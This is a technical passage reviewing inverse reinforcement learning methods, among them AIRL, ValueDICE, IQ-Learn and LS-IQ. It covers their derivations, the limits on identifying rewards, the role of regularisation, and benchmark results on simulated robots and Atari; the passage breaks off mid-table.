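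A small gradient does not guarantee an accurate reward. With a neural reward, the method is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point of the likelihood. When the reward is linear in fixed features, the method approaches the best fit, and the weights are unique if the analyst knows the reward of a reference action. Without that known reward, the guarantee covers only the policy. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) also updates policy and reward in a single loop and claims guarantees for the recovered reward. Its algorithm does not need the exact Q-values or infinitely long sample trajectories that an earlier algorithm required.

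### Working from a fixed log

So far the learner has needed a known transition model or an environment to act in. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, replace both with a model of the dynamics. They fit it to recorded transitions, which can come from agents worse than the expert, and then run the same alternation inside the model. The model is an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state. A penalty U(s,a), which is zero or negative, discourages the learner from going where the model is uncertain:

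Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + U(s,a) + γ E_model[V(s′)]

In the experiments, the reward includes a penalty equal to minus the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts. The penalty lowers the Q-values through the Bellman equation. This addresses overrated actions that no later experience will correct.

The penalty U also changes what the learned reward r means, because the expert's choices constrain only the sum r + U. If the expert takes an action with a penalty of −1, r has to be 1 higher than it would be without the penalty to explain the same behaviour. The predicted spread includes randomness in the environment as well as uncertainty from limited data, so in a noisy environment this distortion would remain however much data the analyst collected.

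Zeng and colleagues prove that the transitions need to cover only the state-action pairs the expert visits. For a softmax expert, this is still a demanding requirement, because it includes every action in every state the expert can reach. The number of transitions needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed shortfall in log-likelihood. This result, too, bounds the distance between policies, not between rewards.

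The method had the highest average return in six of nine tests, which covered three simulated robots with three sets of recorded transitions each. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, it scored 7,641 with transitions from a mediocre policy and 11,231 when the transitions included expert data. The expert scored 12,175 and behavioural cloning scored 4,472. On the one-legged hopper, with transitions from a mediocre policy, the method scored 2,453, below behavioural cloning's 2,801.

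In a further experiment to test the reward itself, the researchers learned a reward from the dataset that included expert data, used it to label the transitions in a weaker dataset, and trained a new policy on those labels. The returns were similar to those from learning a reward directly on the weaker dataset. But both datasets had the same robots and dynamics, so a heavily shaped reward could have passed this test too.

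### Adversarial imitation and adversarial IRL

Adversarial methods replace the likelihood with a classifier. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, a discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, while the learner trains to produce pairs that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's. If the learner succeeds, its occupancy measure equals the expert's.

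GAIL does not produce a reward. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, a page in the documentation of the econirl software package, explains that the optimal discriminator's log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. Once the learner matches the expert, that ratio is 1 everywhere, so the discriminator provides no signal for training a new agent.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the discriminator a structure that contains a reward. Their method, AIRL, calculates the probability that a transition came from the expert as

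D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

where π is the learner's current policy and the score f is

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is a reward network and h is a value network. The two h terms have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and leave g free of it. Both networks learn only from the classification loss, so h, unlike the value network in deep Q-learning, has no Bellman target.

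In each round, the learner collects trajectories, and the discriminator trains on these and the expert's trajectories. The learner then updates its policy with log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. This reward simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so the learner maximises the sum of f and its policy's entropy. Finn and colleagues had earlier proposed classifying whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues tried this, the estimates were too noisy for effective learning, so AIRL classifies single transitions.

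### Why the score becomes the advantage

Suppose the learner has come to match the expert exactly. Every transition is then as likely to come from one as from the other, so the best discriminator always answers 1/2. D equals 1/2 only when exp f = π(a|s), and π is now the expert's policy, so

f(s,a,s′) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The score is the expert's advantage. Kang points out that this adds no new information, because fitting the policy by maximum likelihood gives the same log probabilities without adversarial training. Any further information about the reward from AIRL has to come from splitting the score into g and h.

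The two rooms show how the split can work. This time the agent earns 1 in room B and 0 in room A, and at each step it chooses where to be next. With γ = 0.9, the soft values are 12.41 for A and 13.41 for B, and the agent chooses B 71 per cent of the time from either room. The ideal score is therefore −0.34 for choosing B and −1.24 for choosing A. The scores of the two choices from A share g(A) and h(A), so their difference of 0.9 equals γ(h(B) − h(A)), and h(B) must be 1 higher than h(A). Choosing B scores the same from either room, so g(A) − h(A) = g(B) − h(B). Therefore g(B) is also 1 higher than g(A), which is the true difference in reward.

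The general argument assumes deterministic transitions and a true reward that depends only on the state. The advantage is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as the score. Write Δ = h − V and δ = g − r for the errors in the two networks. Subtracting the advantage from the score gives

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0

for every possible transition. If s can lead to two different next states, Δ must be equal in both. When chains of such pairs connect all the states, Δ is a single constant c, and δ equals (1 − γ)c. The reward network has then found the true reward up to a constant, and h has found the soft value up to a constant.

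### What fails when a condition does not hold

If g can depend on the action, any function h works. With h at zero, g is the uninformative reward log π described earlier. If g depends only on the state but the true reward depends on more than the state, no choice of g and h can reproduce the agent that prefers staying in whichever room it is in, so the discriminator can't reach the ideal answer.

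*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps an action-dependent reward and ties the potential h to empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over what happens next. This stops h from varying freely, but it would generally give the true reward only if the expert's soft value and empowerment differed by a constant. An anchor action has a firmer basis, because Kang shows that, in a deterministic environment, an anchor and AIRL's advantage together determine an action-dependent reward, and econirl describes a variant of AIRL that uses anchors.

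Random transitions are a problem even when the reward depends only on the state, because the advantage depends on the agent's choice, while the score also depends on where the agent ends up. If a move towards room B leaves the agent in room A one time in five, the same choice gets two scores that differ by γ(h(B) − h(A)), and the discriminator can't output 1/2 for both unless h is equal in the two rooms.

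A 2024 method by Zhan and colleagues, which Kang discusses, replaces h(s′) with its average under a learned transition model. That removes the mismatch, but g may still be ambiguous. Suppose one action always leads to state x, and the other leads to y or z with equal probability. Raising h by 1 at y and lowering it by 1 at z changes neither action's average. Unless other transitions rule this out, g can shift at y and z to keep every score the same. Fu and colleagues state a theorem on state-only rewards that doesn't require deterministic transitions, but their proof infers equal potentials from equal averages, which is invalid in this case.

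The connections between states matter because each disconnected group can have its own constant, as in the earlier example of an agent that alternates between day and night. Coverage can also fail more simply when an agent never returns to a starting state, because the score then contains only the difference g − h for that state. Adding 5 to both g and h there leaves every score unchanged but makes the state look 5 better than it is.

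The last condition is that training actually reaches the equilibrium. Before then, an unrestricted discriminator at its best has the score

f = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s))

where d_E(s) and d_π(s) are the discounted frequencies with which the expert and the learner visit the state. This follows from setting f − log π(a|s) equal to the log ratio of the two occupancy measures. If the learner visits room B half as often as the expert does, every score in B is too high by log 2 ≈ 0.69. Because the excess depends only on the state, g can absorb it as reward. It disappears once the learner visits B often enough, so during training g partly measures where the learner still has to go. A run that stops early or keeps cycling leaves some of this in the final reward.

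Kang notes that AIRL inherits the instabilities of adversarial training, which can fail to converge, settle at a poor solution or collapse onto a narrow range of behaviour. AIRL also needs fresh trajectories from every new version of the learner, so it cannot be trained from a fixed log alone.

### Transfer to new dynamics

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state had a reward. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it under new transitions was optimal. With an action-dependent g, it recovered a shaped advantage, and the resulting policy was barely better than random. Random problems suit the method because the four actions have unrelated effects in each state, which leaves few ways for a shaping potential to be mixed into the learned reward.

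They then moved a wall in a simulated maze between training and testing, blocking the original route to the goal. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In a harder test, they learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" robot and used it to train an ant with two shrunken, disabled front legs. This ant learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with their maximum-likelihood method, ML-IRL, and with f-IRL, which fits a state-only reward to how often the expert visits each state.

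| What the disabled ant used | Return | Source |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 | Fu and colleagues |
| AIRL reward, state-only | 130.3 | Fu and colleagues |
| Reward from the whole-trajectory method, state-only | −43.4 | Fu and colleagues |
| GAIL policy, no retraining | −58.8 | Fu and colleagues |
| True reward | 320.2 | Zeng and colleagues |
| ML-IRL reward, state-only | 187.7 | Zeng and colleagues |
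| f-IRL reward | 156.5 | Zeng and colleagues |

AIRL was a clear advance in 2017, though it reached only 41 per cent of the return from the true reward. The later study lists exactly the original figure for AIRL, 130.3, so Zeng and colleagues may have copied it instead of rerunning the method, and AIRL and ML-IRL may not have been tested under the same conditions.

Restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's score on the half-cheetah when no transfer was involved. AIRL scored 1,840 with an action-dependent reward, slightly above the expert's 1,811, but 892 with a state-only one. In the later study, the same restriction lowered ML-IRL's score by only 4 per cent, so the missing action penalties may not explain all of AIRL's drop.

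Zeng and colleagues also trained AIRL directly on the disabled ant, using demonstrations from the healthy one. AIRL scored −5.4, while ML-IRL scored 221.5. An ant with two useless legs cannot reproduce a healthy ant's movements, so AIRL could not reach the equilibrium its analysis assumes. On the standard imitation tasks, they left AIRL out of their results because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning, and they cite two other papers that report the same difficulty.

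## IQ-Learn: one Q-network in place of a reward and a policy

AIRL trains a reward network, a value network and a policy, and it learns a usable reward only if this adversarial training converges. IQ-Learn, short for inverse soft-Q learning, needs only one Q-network when the actions are discrete. The softmax of the Q-values gives the policy, and the inverse soft Bellman operator gives the reward. When Garg and colleagues published the method in 2021, its main attraction was that it turned an adversarial problem into the maximisation of a single function.

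### Earlier methods without a reward network

The idea of computing a reward from a value function predates IQ-Learn. Garg and colleagues credit Piot, Geist and Pietquin, among others, with a similar inverse Bellman operator, which those researchers used to relate imitation learning to IRL. Geist later co-authored IQ-Learn.

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, fixes the reward in advance. Every step in the expert's demonstrations gets a reward of 1, every step the learner takes gets 0, and soft Q-learning trains the learner on these rewards. This gives the learner an incentive to return to states the expert visited, which behavioural cloning does not. But the reward depends only on who took a step, not on how good the step was. If training draws equally from both sources and the learner behaves like the expert, every state-action pair gets 1 half the time and 0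 half the time, so the average reward is 0.5 everywhere. Garg and colleagues argue that the labelling can also cause numerical instability near convergence, because the solution shifts with each random sample.

ValueDICE is closer to IQ-Learn. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, set out to minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's. The usual way to estimate it trains a function x(s,a) on an average over the learner's own visits, which requires new data after every policy update. Kostrikov and colleagues removed that average by writing x as ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)], where a′ is the learner's choice in s′. Along the learner's path, all values of ν after the first then cancel, which leaves

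max over π, min over ν: log E_expert[exp(ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)])] − (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

This requires only the expert's transitions and some starting states. The network ν is a Q-function for a cost, the logarithm of the ratio between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, and the policy learns to choose actions with a low ν. As in GAIL, the ratio is 1 once the learner matches the expert, so the cost is zero and no reward can be recovered from it. The policy and ν are also still trained against each other. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge that their gradients are biased, because the formula applies a logarithm and an exponential to averages estimated from small samples, but the bias did little harm on their benchmarks.

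ValueDICE beat behavioural cloning even when both learned from a fixed log of a single expert trajectory. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) traced much of this advantage to regularisation. Cloning also came close to the expert when they added weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training. ValueDICE had its own regulariser, and it could still beat plain cloning with γ set to 0, when its objective ignores where actions lead. For γ = 0, Li and colleagues prove that the cloning solution is one of the optima of ValueDICE's objective, provided the states and actions fit in a table. They expect the same for larger γ but found it technically hard to prove. Kang writes that differences in architecture and regularisation can entirely explain the gains, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports.

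Li and colleagues also found that ValueDICE fails, and does worse than GAIL, when the log contains only a subsample of the steps in the expert's trajectory. They point out that standard simulated-robot tasks favor cloning because transitions are deterministic and episodes start from a narrow range of states, so a cloned policy has little chance to drift.

### From a reward to a Q-function

IQ-Learn starts from the maximum-entropy problem described earlier, which maximises E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r) over the reward r and minimises it over the learner's policy π. The averages use occupancy measures scaled to sum to 1. The derivation replaces r with Q and then eliminates π.

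For any policy π, whether or not it is the best one for the reward, let

V^π(s) = E[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)], with a drawn from π

This is the soft value of following π. The reward that makes Q the soft Q-function of π is r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s′)]. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, rewards and Q-functions correspond one-to-one. With π fixed, the equation is linear in Q, and because γ is below 1, it has exactly one solution for each reward. Searching over rewards and policies is therefore equivalent to searching over Q-functions and policies.

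The substitution simplifies the learner's half of the objective, E_π[r] + H(π). The reward plus the entropy bonus, averaged over the learner's actions in a state, equals V^π(s) − γE[V^π(s′)]. Adding this up along the learner's path cancels every value except the first, as in ValueDICE, so the learner's half equals (1 − γ)E[V^π(s₀)].

The next step removes the policy. V^π(s) equals the ordinary soft value V(s) minus the KL divergence between π and the softmax of the Q-values in that state. It is therefore highest when π is the softmax. Since a higher V^π lowers both the implied reward of the expert's steps and the objective as a whole, the softmax is the policy that minimises the objective, and the inner loop of reinforcement learning is no longer needed. The remaining problem is to maximise

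J(Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

where φ(r) is the reward minus the penalty on it. The first term asks for high implicit rewards on the expert's steps, and the second prevents the method from achieving this simply by raising the value of everything.

Garg and colleagues mostly use a squared penalty on the reward, r²/(4α), averaged over the expert's steps, where a larger α means a weaker penalty. Learning with this penalty amounts to minimising the chi-squared divergence between the learner's and expert's occupancy measures, minus the learner's entropy. Limiting the range of the reward instead leads to the total variation distance, and requiring a smooth reward leads to the Wasserstein-1 distance. The Wasserstein version was harder to stabilise on complex tasks.

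### How well behaved the objective is

J is concave in the Q-values, so gradient ascent on them can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one. The soft value is a convex function of the Q-values, and both the implicit reward and the second term of J subtract it, so both are concave in Q. Applying φ to the implicit reward preserves concavity as long as φ is concave and never decreases.

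The chi-squared version only partly meets that last condition. Its φ(r) = r − r²/(4α) rises until r = 2α and then falls, so the concavity proof doesn't cover Q-functions that imply rewards above 2α. In an appendix, Garg and colleagues show that the solution is still unique and lies in the region where φ rises, but they concede that the objective is less well behaved elsewhere.

The objective's concavity in Q also doesn't make it concave in a network's weights. Suppose a tiny network computes a Q-value as the product of two weights, and the objective is highest when the Q-value is 2. The weights (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both reach the maximum, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives a Q-value of 0 and a lower objective. A concave function cannot dip between two maxima. The guarantee of a single peak therefore applies to tables and to networks that are linear in their weights, but not to the deep networks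 in the experiments.

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) also object, in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, that IQ-Learn has to rely heavily on regularisation. Without the entropy term and the penalty, IQ-Learn has the same objective as their method for a given Q and π. This objective is the average of Q over the expert's actions minus its average over the learner's actions in the same states. IQ-Learn first picks the best policy for each Q and then optimises over Q. Without entropy, the best policy always takes the highest-valued action, so the function to maximise becomes E_expert[Q(s,a) − max_b Q(s,b)]. This function has kinks where actions tie for the highest value, and a Q-function of zero everywhere maximises it.

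Moulin and colleagues' algorithm, SPOIL, optimises in the opposite order. It first finds the Q-function in a bounded class that best separates the expert's actions from the current policy's, then shifts the policy a little towards actions with higher Q-values. If every policy's Q-function is a weighted sum of known features, SPOIL needs on the order of 1/ε² expert samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the expert's return, however complicated the expert's policy is. They see no clear way to prove a similar bound for IQ-Learn's objective. The two methods performed about equally well on three standard control tasks, which suggests that good imitation on those tasks does not depend on computing a reward.

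### The two training algorithms

In principle, J needs only expert transitions and a sample of starting states. When Garg and colleagues estimated the second term from starting states alone, however, the network overfitted their values. They replaced it using the fact that, for the discounted visits of any policy, the average of V(s) − γV(s′) equals (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]. For discrete actions, each training step then goes as follows:

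1. Draw a batch of expert transitions. If the learner can act in the environment, add an equally large batch from its replay buffer.
2. Compute the implicit reward Q(s,a) − γV(s′) of each expert transition, and average φ over these rewards.
3. Subtract the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over the whole batch.
4. Adjust the network's weights to increase the result.

The change takes fewer than 15 lines of code on top of standard soft Q-learning.

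With continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's joints, the sum inside the soft value becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute. A second network then represents the policy, and V^π replaces V. Training alternates between updating Q to increase the objective and moving the policy towards the softmax of Q with the update from soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. In ValueDICE, the policy instead follows the gradient of the shared objective. Garg and colleagues show that this can move the policy away from the softmax where φ is decreasing, whereas their update always moves it towards the softmax.

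The version that ran on simulated robots departed from the derivation by applying the penalty to the learner's steps as well as the expert's, to make the Q-values more stable, and by using slowly updated target networks. The temperature also needed tuning, to 0.01 on the robots and between 0.001 and 0.0001 on Atari. After training, the implicit reward of a single transition is Q(s,a) − γV(s′), which averages to r(s,a) over the possible next states. During training, squaring this single-sample estimate adds a bias when transitions are random.

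### The 2021 results

IQ-Learn's most striking results came from simulated robots, where each method received one complete demonstration and could practise in the environment. Garg and colleagues report these average returns:

| Robot | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,274 |
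| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

The gap was largest on the humanoid, the most complex of the five. With ten demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored 5,288, behavioural cloning 2,057, ValueDICE 2,001 and GAIL 372. The cloning baseline may have been weaker than necessary, since Li and colleagues later got better results by adding weight decay, but this would not explain IQ-Learn's lead over the other methods.

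On Atari games, the experts were trained DQN agents and each method received 20 demonstrations. IQ-Learn scored 807 on Space Invaders against the expert's 823, 19 against 21 on Pong, and 320 against 376 on Breakout. It did relatively worse on BeamRider, with 3,025 against 4,295, but beat the expert on Qbert, with 12,940 against 11,496. On a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1, it scored three to seven times as high as SQIL. GAIL and ValueDICE stayed near random play even after a million steps.

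A third set of tests used only a fixed log, on three small control tasks. With one trajectory, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and nearly matched it on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. These logs kept only every twentieth step of a trajectory, or every fifth on the third task, LunarLander. Li and colleagues found that ValueDICE, one of the baselines, fails under this kind of subsampling, a problem that does not affect the robot results.

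Garg and colleagues also measured how closely IQ-Learn's implicit rewards correlated with the true ones. On the hopper, the correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. IQ-Learn's correlation was 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on the half-cheetah and 0.67 on Pong. In a small grid world, IQ-Learn found rewards very similar to those of classical maximum-entropy IRL in less than a third of the time.

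The hopper figure compares total rewards over whole episodes, which are easier to get right than the reward of each step. Adding up an episode cancels most of a shaping term when γ is close to 1, so a heavily shaped reward can still give nearly the right totals. If better episodes last longer, even a constant positive reward per step would correlate with the true totals. The correlation of 0.99 is good evidence that the learned reward can rank episodes on the hopper, but much weaker evidence that the reward for a particular movement is correct.

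### Behavioural cloning inside the objective

To see what the data contribute to the reward, remove the penalty, so that φ(r) is just r. The identity that replaced the starting states in training also holds for the expert's visits, so we can write the second term of J as an average over the expert's steps:

J(Q) = E_expert[Q(s,a) − γV(s′)] − E_expert[V(s) − γV(s′)] = E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)]

The values of the next states cancel, leaving the advantage, which for a softmax policy is log π(a|s). Kang shows that maximising IQ-Learn's objective without its penalty is therefore the same as maximising the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which is behavioural cloning.

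The earlier stop-or-go example confirms this. Without the scaling by 1 − γ, the expert's expected discounted return under the true reward is 1.42, and the soft value of the starting state is 2.25. The difference, −0.83, equals the expected discounted sum of the log probabilities of the expert's choices.

The cancellation also shows why the unpenalised objective can't determine a reward. Adding an offset that depends only on the state to Q(s,a) raises V(s) by the same amount, so the objective stays the same while the implicit reward changes by potential shaping.

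This is consistent with the lemma that, for a fixed policy, rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one. Adding 5 to both Q-values in state 2, as before, gives a different Q-function with a different reward, as the lemma requires, but both Q-functions fit the expert's choices equally well. Garg and colleagues also prove that the full problem has a unique solution, but that result assumes a strongly convex penalty.

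### How the penalty chooses a reward

With the chi-squared penalty and a fixed log of expert transitions, IQ-Learn minimises

E_expert[V(s) − Q(s,a)] + (1/4α) E_expert[(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))²]

The first term is the cloning loss, which trains the Q-network to imitate the expert. The second is the squared soft Bellman error, which fits the same network to a reward of zero. Garg and colleagues note that this objective is the same as that of conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed data with known rewards, when all rewards are zero.

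The penalty is the only part of this loss that links values in different states. It keeps each Q-value reasonably close to the discounted value of the next state, which stops the state offsets from drifting to any level during training. Garg and colleagues trained on one CartPole trajectory with γ at either 0.99 or 0. Training was stable at 0.99, but at 0 the agent's performance deteriorated badly, which they take as evidence that knowledge of the dynamics helps. In this loss, however, γ appears only in the penalty, so the experiment compares two regularisers, one that pulls Q-values towards the discounted value of the next state and one that pulls them towards zero.

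The penalty affects the policy as well as the reward. At the exact solution, raising the reward of one state-action pair slightly must leave the objective unchanged, which gives

r(s,a) = 2α(1 − ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_expert(s,a))

where ρ is the occupancy measure. If the learner matched the expert perfectly, this reward would be zero everywhere, and a reward of zero would make the learner choose at random. The solution is therefore a compromise in which the learner falls somewhat short of the expert. Take state 2 as a one-step problem in which the expert turns left 88 per cent of the time because left pays 2 and right pays 0. With α = 1, IQ-Learn's exact solution turns left only 81 per cent of the time, and its rewards are 0.17 and −1.25. With a much weaker penalty, the learner approaches 88 per cent and the rewards approach 0.24 and −1.76. These have the right difference of 2, but the penalty has set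 their level so that the expert earns zero on average.

Over several steps, a weak penalty selects, among all the rewards that explain the expert perfectly, the one with the smallest expected discounted sum of squared rewards along the expert's path. For the full stop-or-go example, with the value after the end of the episode held at zero, the result is as follows:

| | True reward | r = log π | Reward the penalty selects |
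|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (state 1) | 1 | −1.25 | −0.33 |
| Go on (state 1) | 0 | −0.34 | 0.13 |
| Turn left (state 2) | 2 | −0.13 | 0.37 |
| Turn right (state 2) | 0 | −2.13 | −1.63 |
| Expert's discounted sum of squared rewards | 2.55 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

All three rewards produce the same behaviour and the same log-likelihood of −0.83. IQ-Learn selects the last because it is the smallest. That reward is higher for going on than for stopping, although the true reward is 0 for going on and 1 for stopping. The penalty has moved part of the large reward for turning left to the step before it. More demonstrations would not correct this, since the calculation already uses the expert's exact probabilities.

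Kang says that the penalty selects a reward but does not statistically identify the true one. An anchor action also relies on information from outside the data, but that information is a checkable fact about the problem, such as the price of a bus engine. The squared penalty would recover the expert's true reward only if that reward were the smallest one that fits the data, and there is rarely a reason to expect that. Later methods such as LS-IQ change the penalty, mainly to make training more stable.

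### What online data add

Garg and colleagues point out that the simplified loss above applies only to a fixed log, and that their method differs when the learner can act in the environment. Half of the batch for the value term then comes from the learner's replay buffer, so the next-state values no longer cancel exactly. Without the penalty, the objective becomes the log-likelihood of the expert's actions plus

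½(E_expert[V(s) − γV(s′)] − E_buffer[V(s) − γV(s′)])

With exact discounted visits, both averages equal (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] and this extra term is zero, so in theory online data do not change the objective. In practice, the log is finite, and replay buffers normally draw old and new steps with equal probability, without discounting. Over long episodes, each average is then roughly 1 − γ times the mean value of the states visited. Maximising the extra term therefore favours higher values for states the expert visits often and lower values for states that only the learner visits.

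This can help imitation a great deal. Garg and colleagues tested it on a problem with three states and 100 steps, in which the first action leads to a side state half the time. One action leads back, but the single demonstration never visited the side state. Behavioural cloning scored 54 on average because it had not learned what to do there. IQ-Learn with online data scored 100, as did SQIL. A learner that can practise finds out which action returns it to familiar states, but regularisation can't extract this from a log that doesn't contain it.

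The same pressure helps less with recovering a reward. It depends on the state offsets, but it sets them according to where the learner and the expert currently differ, much as AIRL's score does before training has converged. As the learner's visits come to match the expert's, the extra term fades and the offsets again depend on the penalty.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge a limitation: their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't be transferred straightforwardly to a new environment. As future work, they suggest training a separate reward model on the finished Q-network. They also derive a version for rewards that depend only on the state, by replacing the expert's actions in the first term of J with the learner's. This version can learn from demonstrations without recorded actions. When imitating the expert in the original hopper environment, it scored 2,507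 with one demonstration and 3,465 with ten.

In the stop-or-go example, the dependence on dynamics matters if the dynamics change so that going on ends the episode immediately instead of leading to state 2. An agent with the true reward would then go on 27 per cent of the time, because the reward for stopping is 1 higher. With the reward that the penalty selected, it would go on 61 per cent of the time, because that reward still credits going on with reward the agent used to collect in state 2.

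## Unstable training in IQ-Learn and methods that address it

IQ-Learn was meant to avoid the instability of adversarial methods, but its training can still fail. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) describes Q-values that explode and agents that learn incorrectly from episodes that end early. Moulin and colleagues add that the objective is hard to maximise when regularisation is weak. Most remedies set part of the reward in advance, which helps training but leaves less of it to be learned from the data.

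### Rewards without a lower limit

In IQ-Learn's derivation, the squared penalty covers only the expert's steps. For any fixed learner, the best reward follows the formula from earlier, 2α(1 − ρ_π/ρ_expert), which cannot exceed 2α but has no lower limit. Suppose α = 1 and the learner takes some action on one step in 10, while the expert takes it on one step in 1,000. The ratio is 100 and the best reward is −198. If the expert's log doesn't contain the action, the objective keeps improving as the reward falls, and only the smoothness of the network limits how far it falls. Early in training, much of what an unskilled learner does is missing from the expert's log.

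Q-values magnify the problem because they add up future rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −198 on every step gives a Q-value of −19,800.

Al-Hafez and colleagues report that the expert-only penalty causes instability when actions are continuous. Garg and colleagues had already penalised the learner's steps too in their robot experiments, without analysing what this does. LS-IQ (least-squares inverse Q-learning) starts from that analysis. With equal weights, the new penalty is

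ψ(r) = (c/2)(E_expert[r²] + E_π[r²])

and the best reward for a fixed learner becomes

r(s,a) = (1/c) × (ρ_expert − ρ_π)/(ρ_expert + ρ_π)

This reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Setting c = 0.5 penalises the expert's steps as much as α = 1 did, but the reward in the example is −1.96 instead of −198. An action that only the learner takes gets a reward of −2.

The new penalty also changes the distance that the method minimises. It is now the chi-squared divergence between the expert's occupancy measure and an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's. The mixture always contains at least half of the expert's share of each pair, so the divergence stays finite even when the two never do the same thing. (Its maximum is 1 under the usual definition. The main text of *LS-IQ* gives 1/2, which agrees with the paper's own proof only for c = 1.)

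Penalising the learner's steps makes the penalty depend on where the learner goes, so the softmax of the Q-values no longer solves the inner problem exactly. The learner should instead maximise r + (c/2)r² plus entropy. LS-IQ can train an additional network to estimate the squared term, but this made little difference in experiments. One likely reason is that r + (c/2)r² rises with r over the whole permitted range, so the correction never changes which of two immediate rewards is larger.

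### A Bellman error with invented rewards

Completing the square shows what the mixture penalty asks of the Q-network. On an expert step, the objective contains

r − (c/2)r² = 1/(2c) − (c/2)(r − 1/c)²

and on a learner step it contains

−r − (c/2)r² = 1/(2c) − (c/2)(r + 1/c)²

Maximising the objective therefore pulls the implicit reward towards 1/c on the expert's steps and towards −1/c on the learner's. Since the implicit reward is Q(s,a) − γV(s′), this is the same as minimising a squared Bellman error with known rewards, which are +2 and −2 when c = 0.5. SQIL uses the same idea with rewards of 1 and 0.

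This lets LS-IQ use techniques from ordinary Q-learning. IQ-Learn already used target networks, but its objective didn't clearly justify them. In LS-IQ, they serve their usual purpose of keeping the regression targets stable. LS-IQ also clips the target network's output to the known range of possible values. For example, if every reward lies between −2 and 2 and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum must lie between −200 and 200. These limits don't cover entropy bonuses, so LS-IQ switches from soft Q-values to ordinary ones and can estimate the entropy separately.

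Recordings of a cyclic movement such as walking often stop at a time limit, so the chain of bootstrapped labels never reaches a state with a known value, and nothing fixes the scale of Q. LS-IQ therefore also replaces the labels for expert steps with the constant 200, the discounted value of receiving a reward of +2 at every step forever. Al-Hafez and colleagues concede that this changes the original problem and that their justification is only intuitive, but found that it helped considerably.

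The constant strongly affects the implicit reward. Suppose the task never ends and the learner matches the expert exactly. With bootstrapped labels, the targets of +2 and −2 average out and the reward is 0 everywhere. With the fixed label, each Q-value settles halfway between 200 and −2 + 0.99V(s′). The solution is Q ≈ 196 everywhere, which implies a reward of 0.01 × 196 = 1.96 for every step. This reward depends only on c and γ, so it would be the same whatever the expert's goal was.

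### When an episode ends early

If a robot falls, the simulator usually stops the episode. Garg and colleagues' code sets the value of what follows to zero. This is correct if the reward after the end is zero, but IQ-Learn infers the rewards, and zero may be better or worse than what the agent receives while the episode continues.

Suppose again that c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, and that a walking robot stumbles into a posture the expert never shows. It can fall at once, or spend 50 steps recovering and then walk like the expert. Each unfamiliar step has a reward of −2. After recovery, the targets for expert and learner cancel, so the remaining value is about 0.

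- Recovering is worth −2 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/0.01 ≈ −79.
- Falling is worth −2 if the value afterwards is zero.
- Falling is worth −2 + 0.99 × (−200) = −200 if the reward of −2 continues forever.

With a terminal value of zero, the robot learns to fall. If rewards are mostly positive, an agent may instead avoid finishing a task so that it can keep collecting them.

LS-IQ uses the third calculation. It gives the absorbing state a value of r/(1 − γ), where r is +2 if the expert reached it and −2 if the learner did. In a toy task, a point had to reach the centre of a square without entering a forbidden area that ended the episode. Agents reached the goal consistently when trained with the corrected value, but not when trained with a terminal value of zero.

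Al-Hafez and colleagues also tested the correction on the simulated humanoid, where the expert's return was 6,233. They used bootstrapped labels for the expert so that the fixed label of 200 would not hide the effect:

| Version of LS-IQ | Q-values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped targets, corrected terminal value | About −200 for steps that end the episode | Learned the task |
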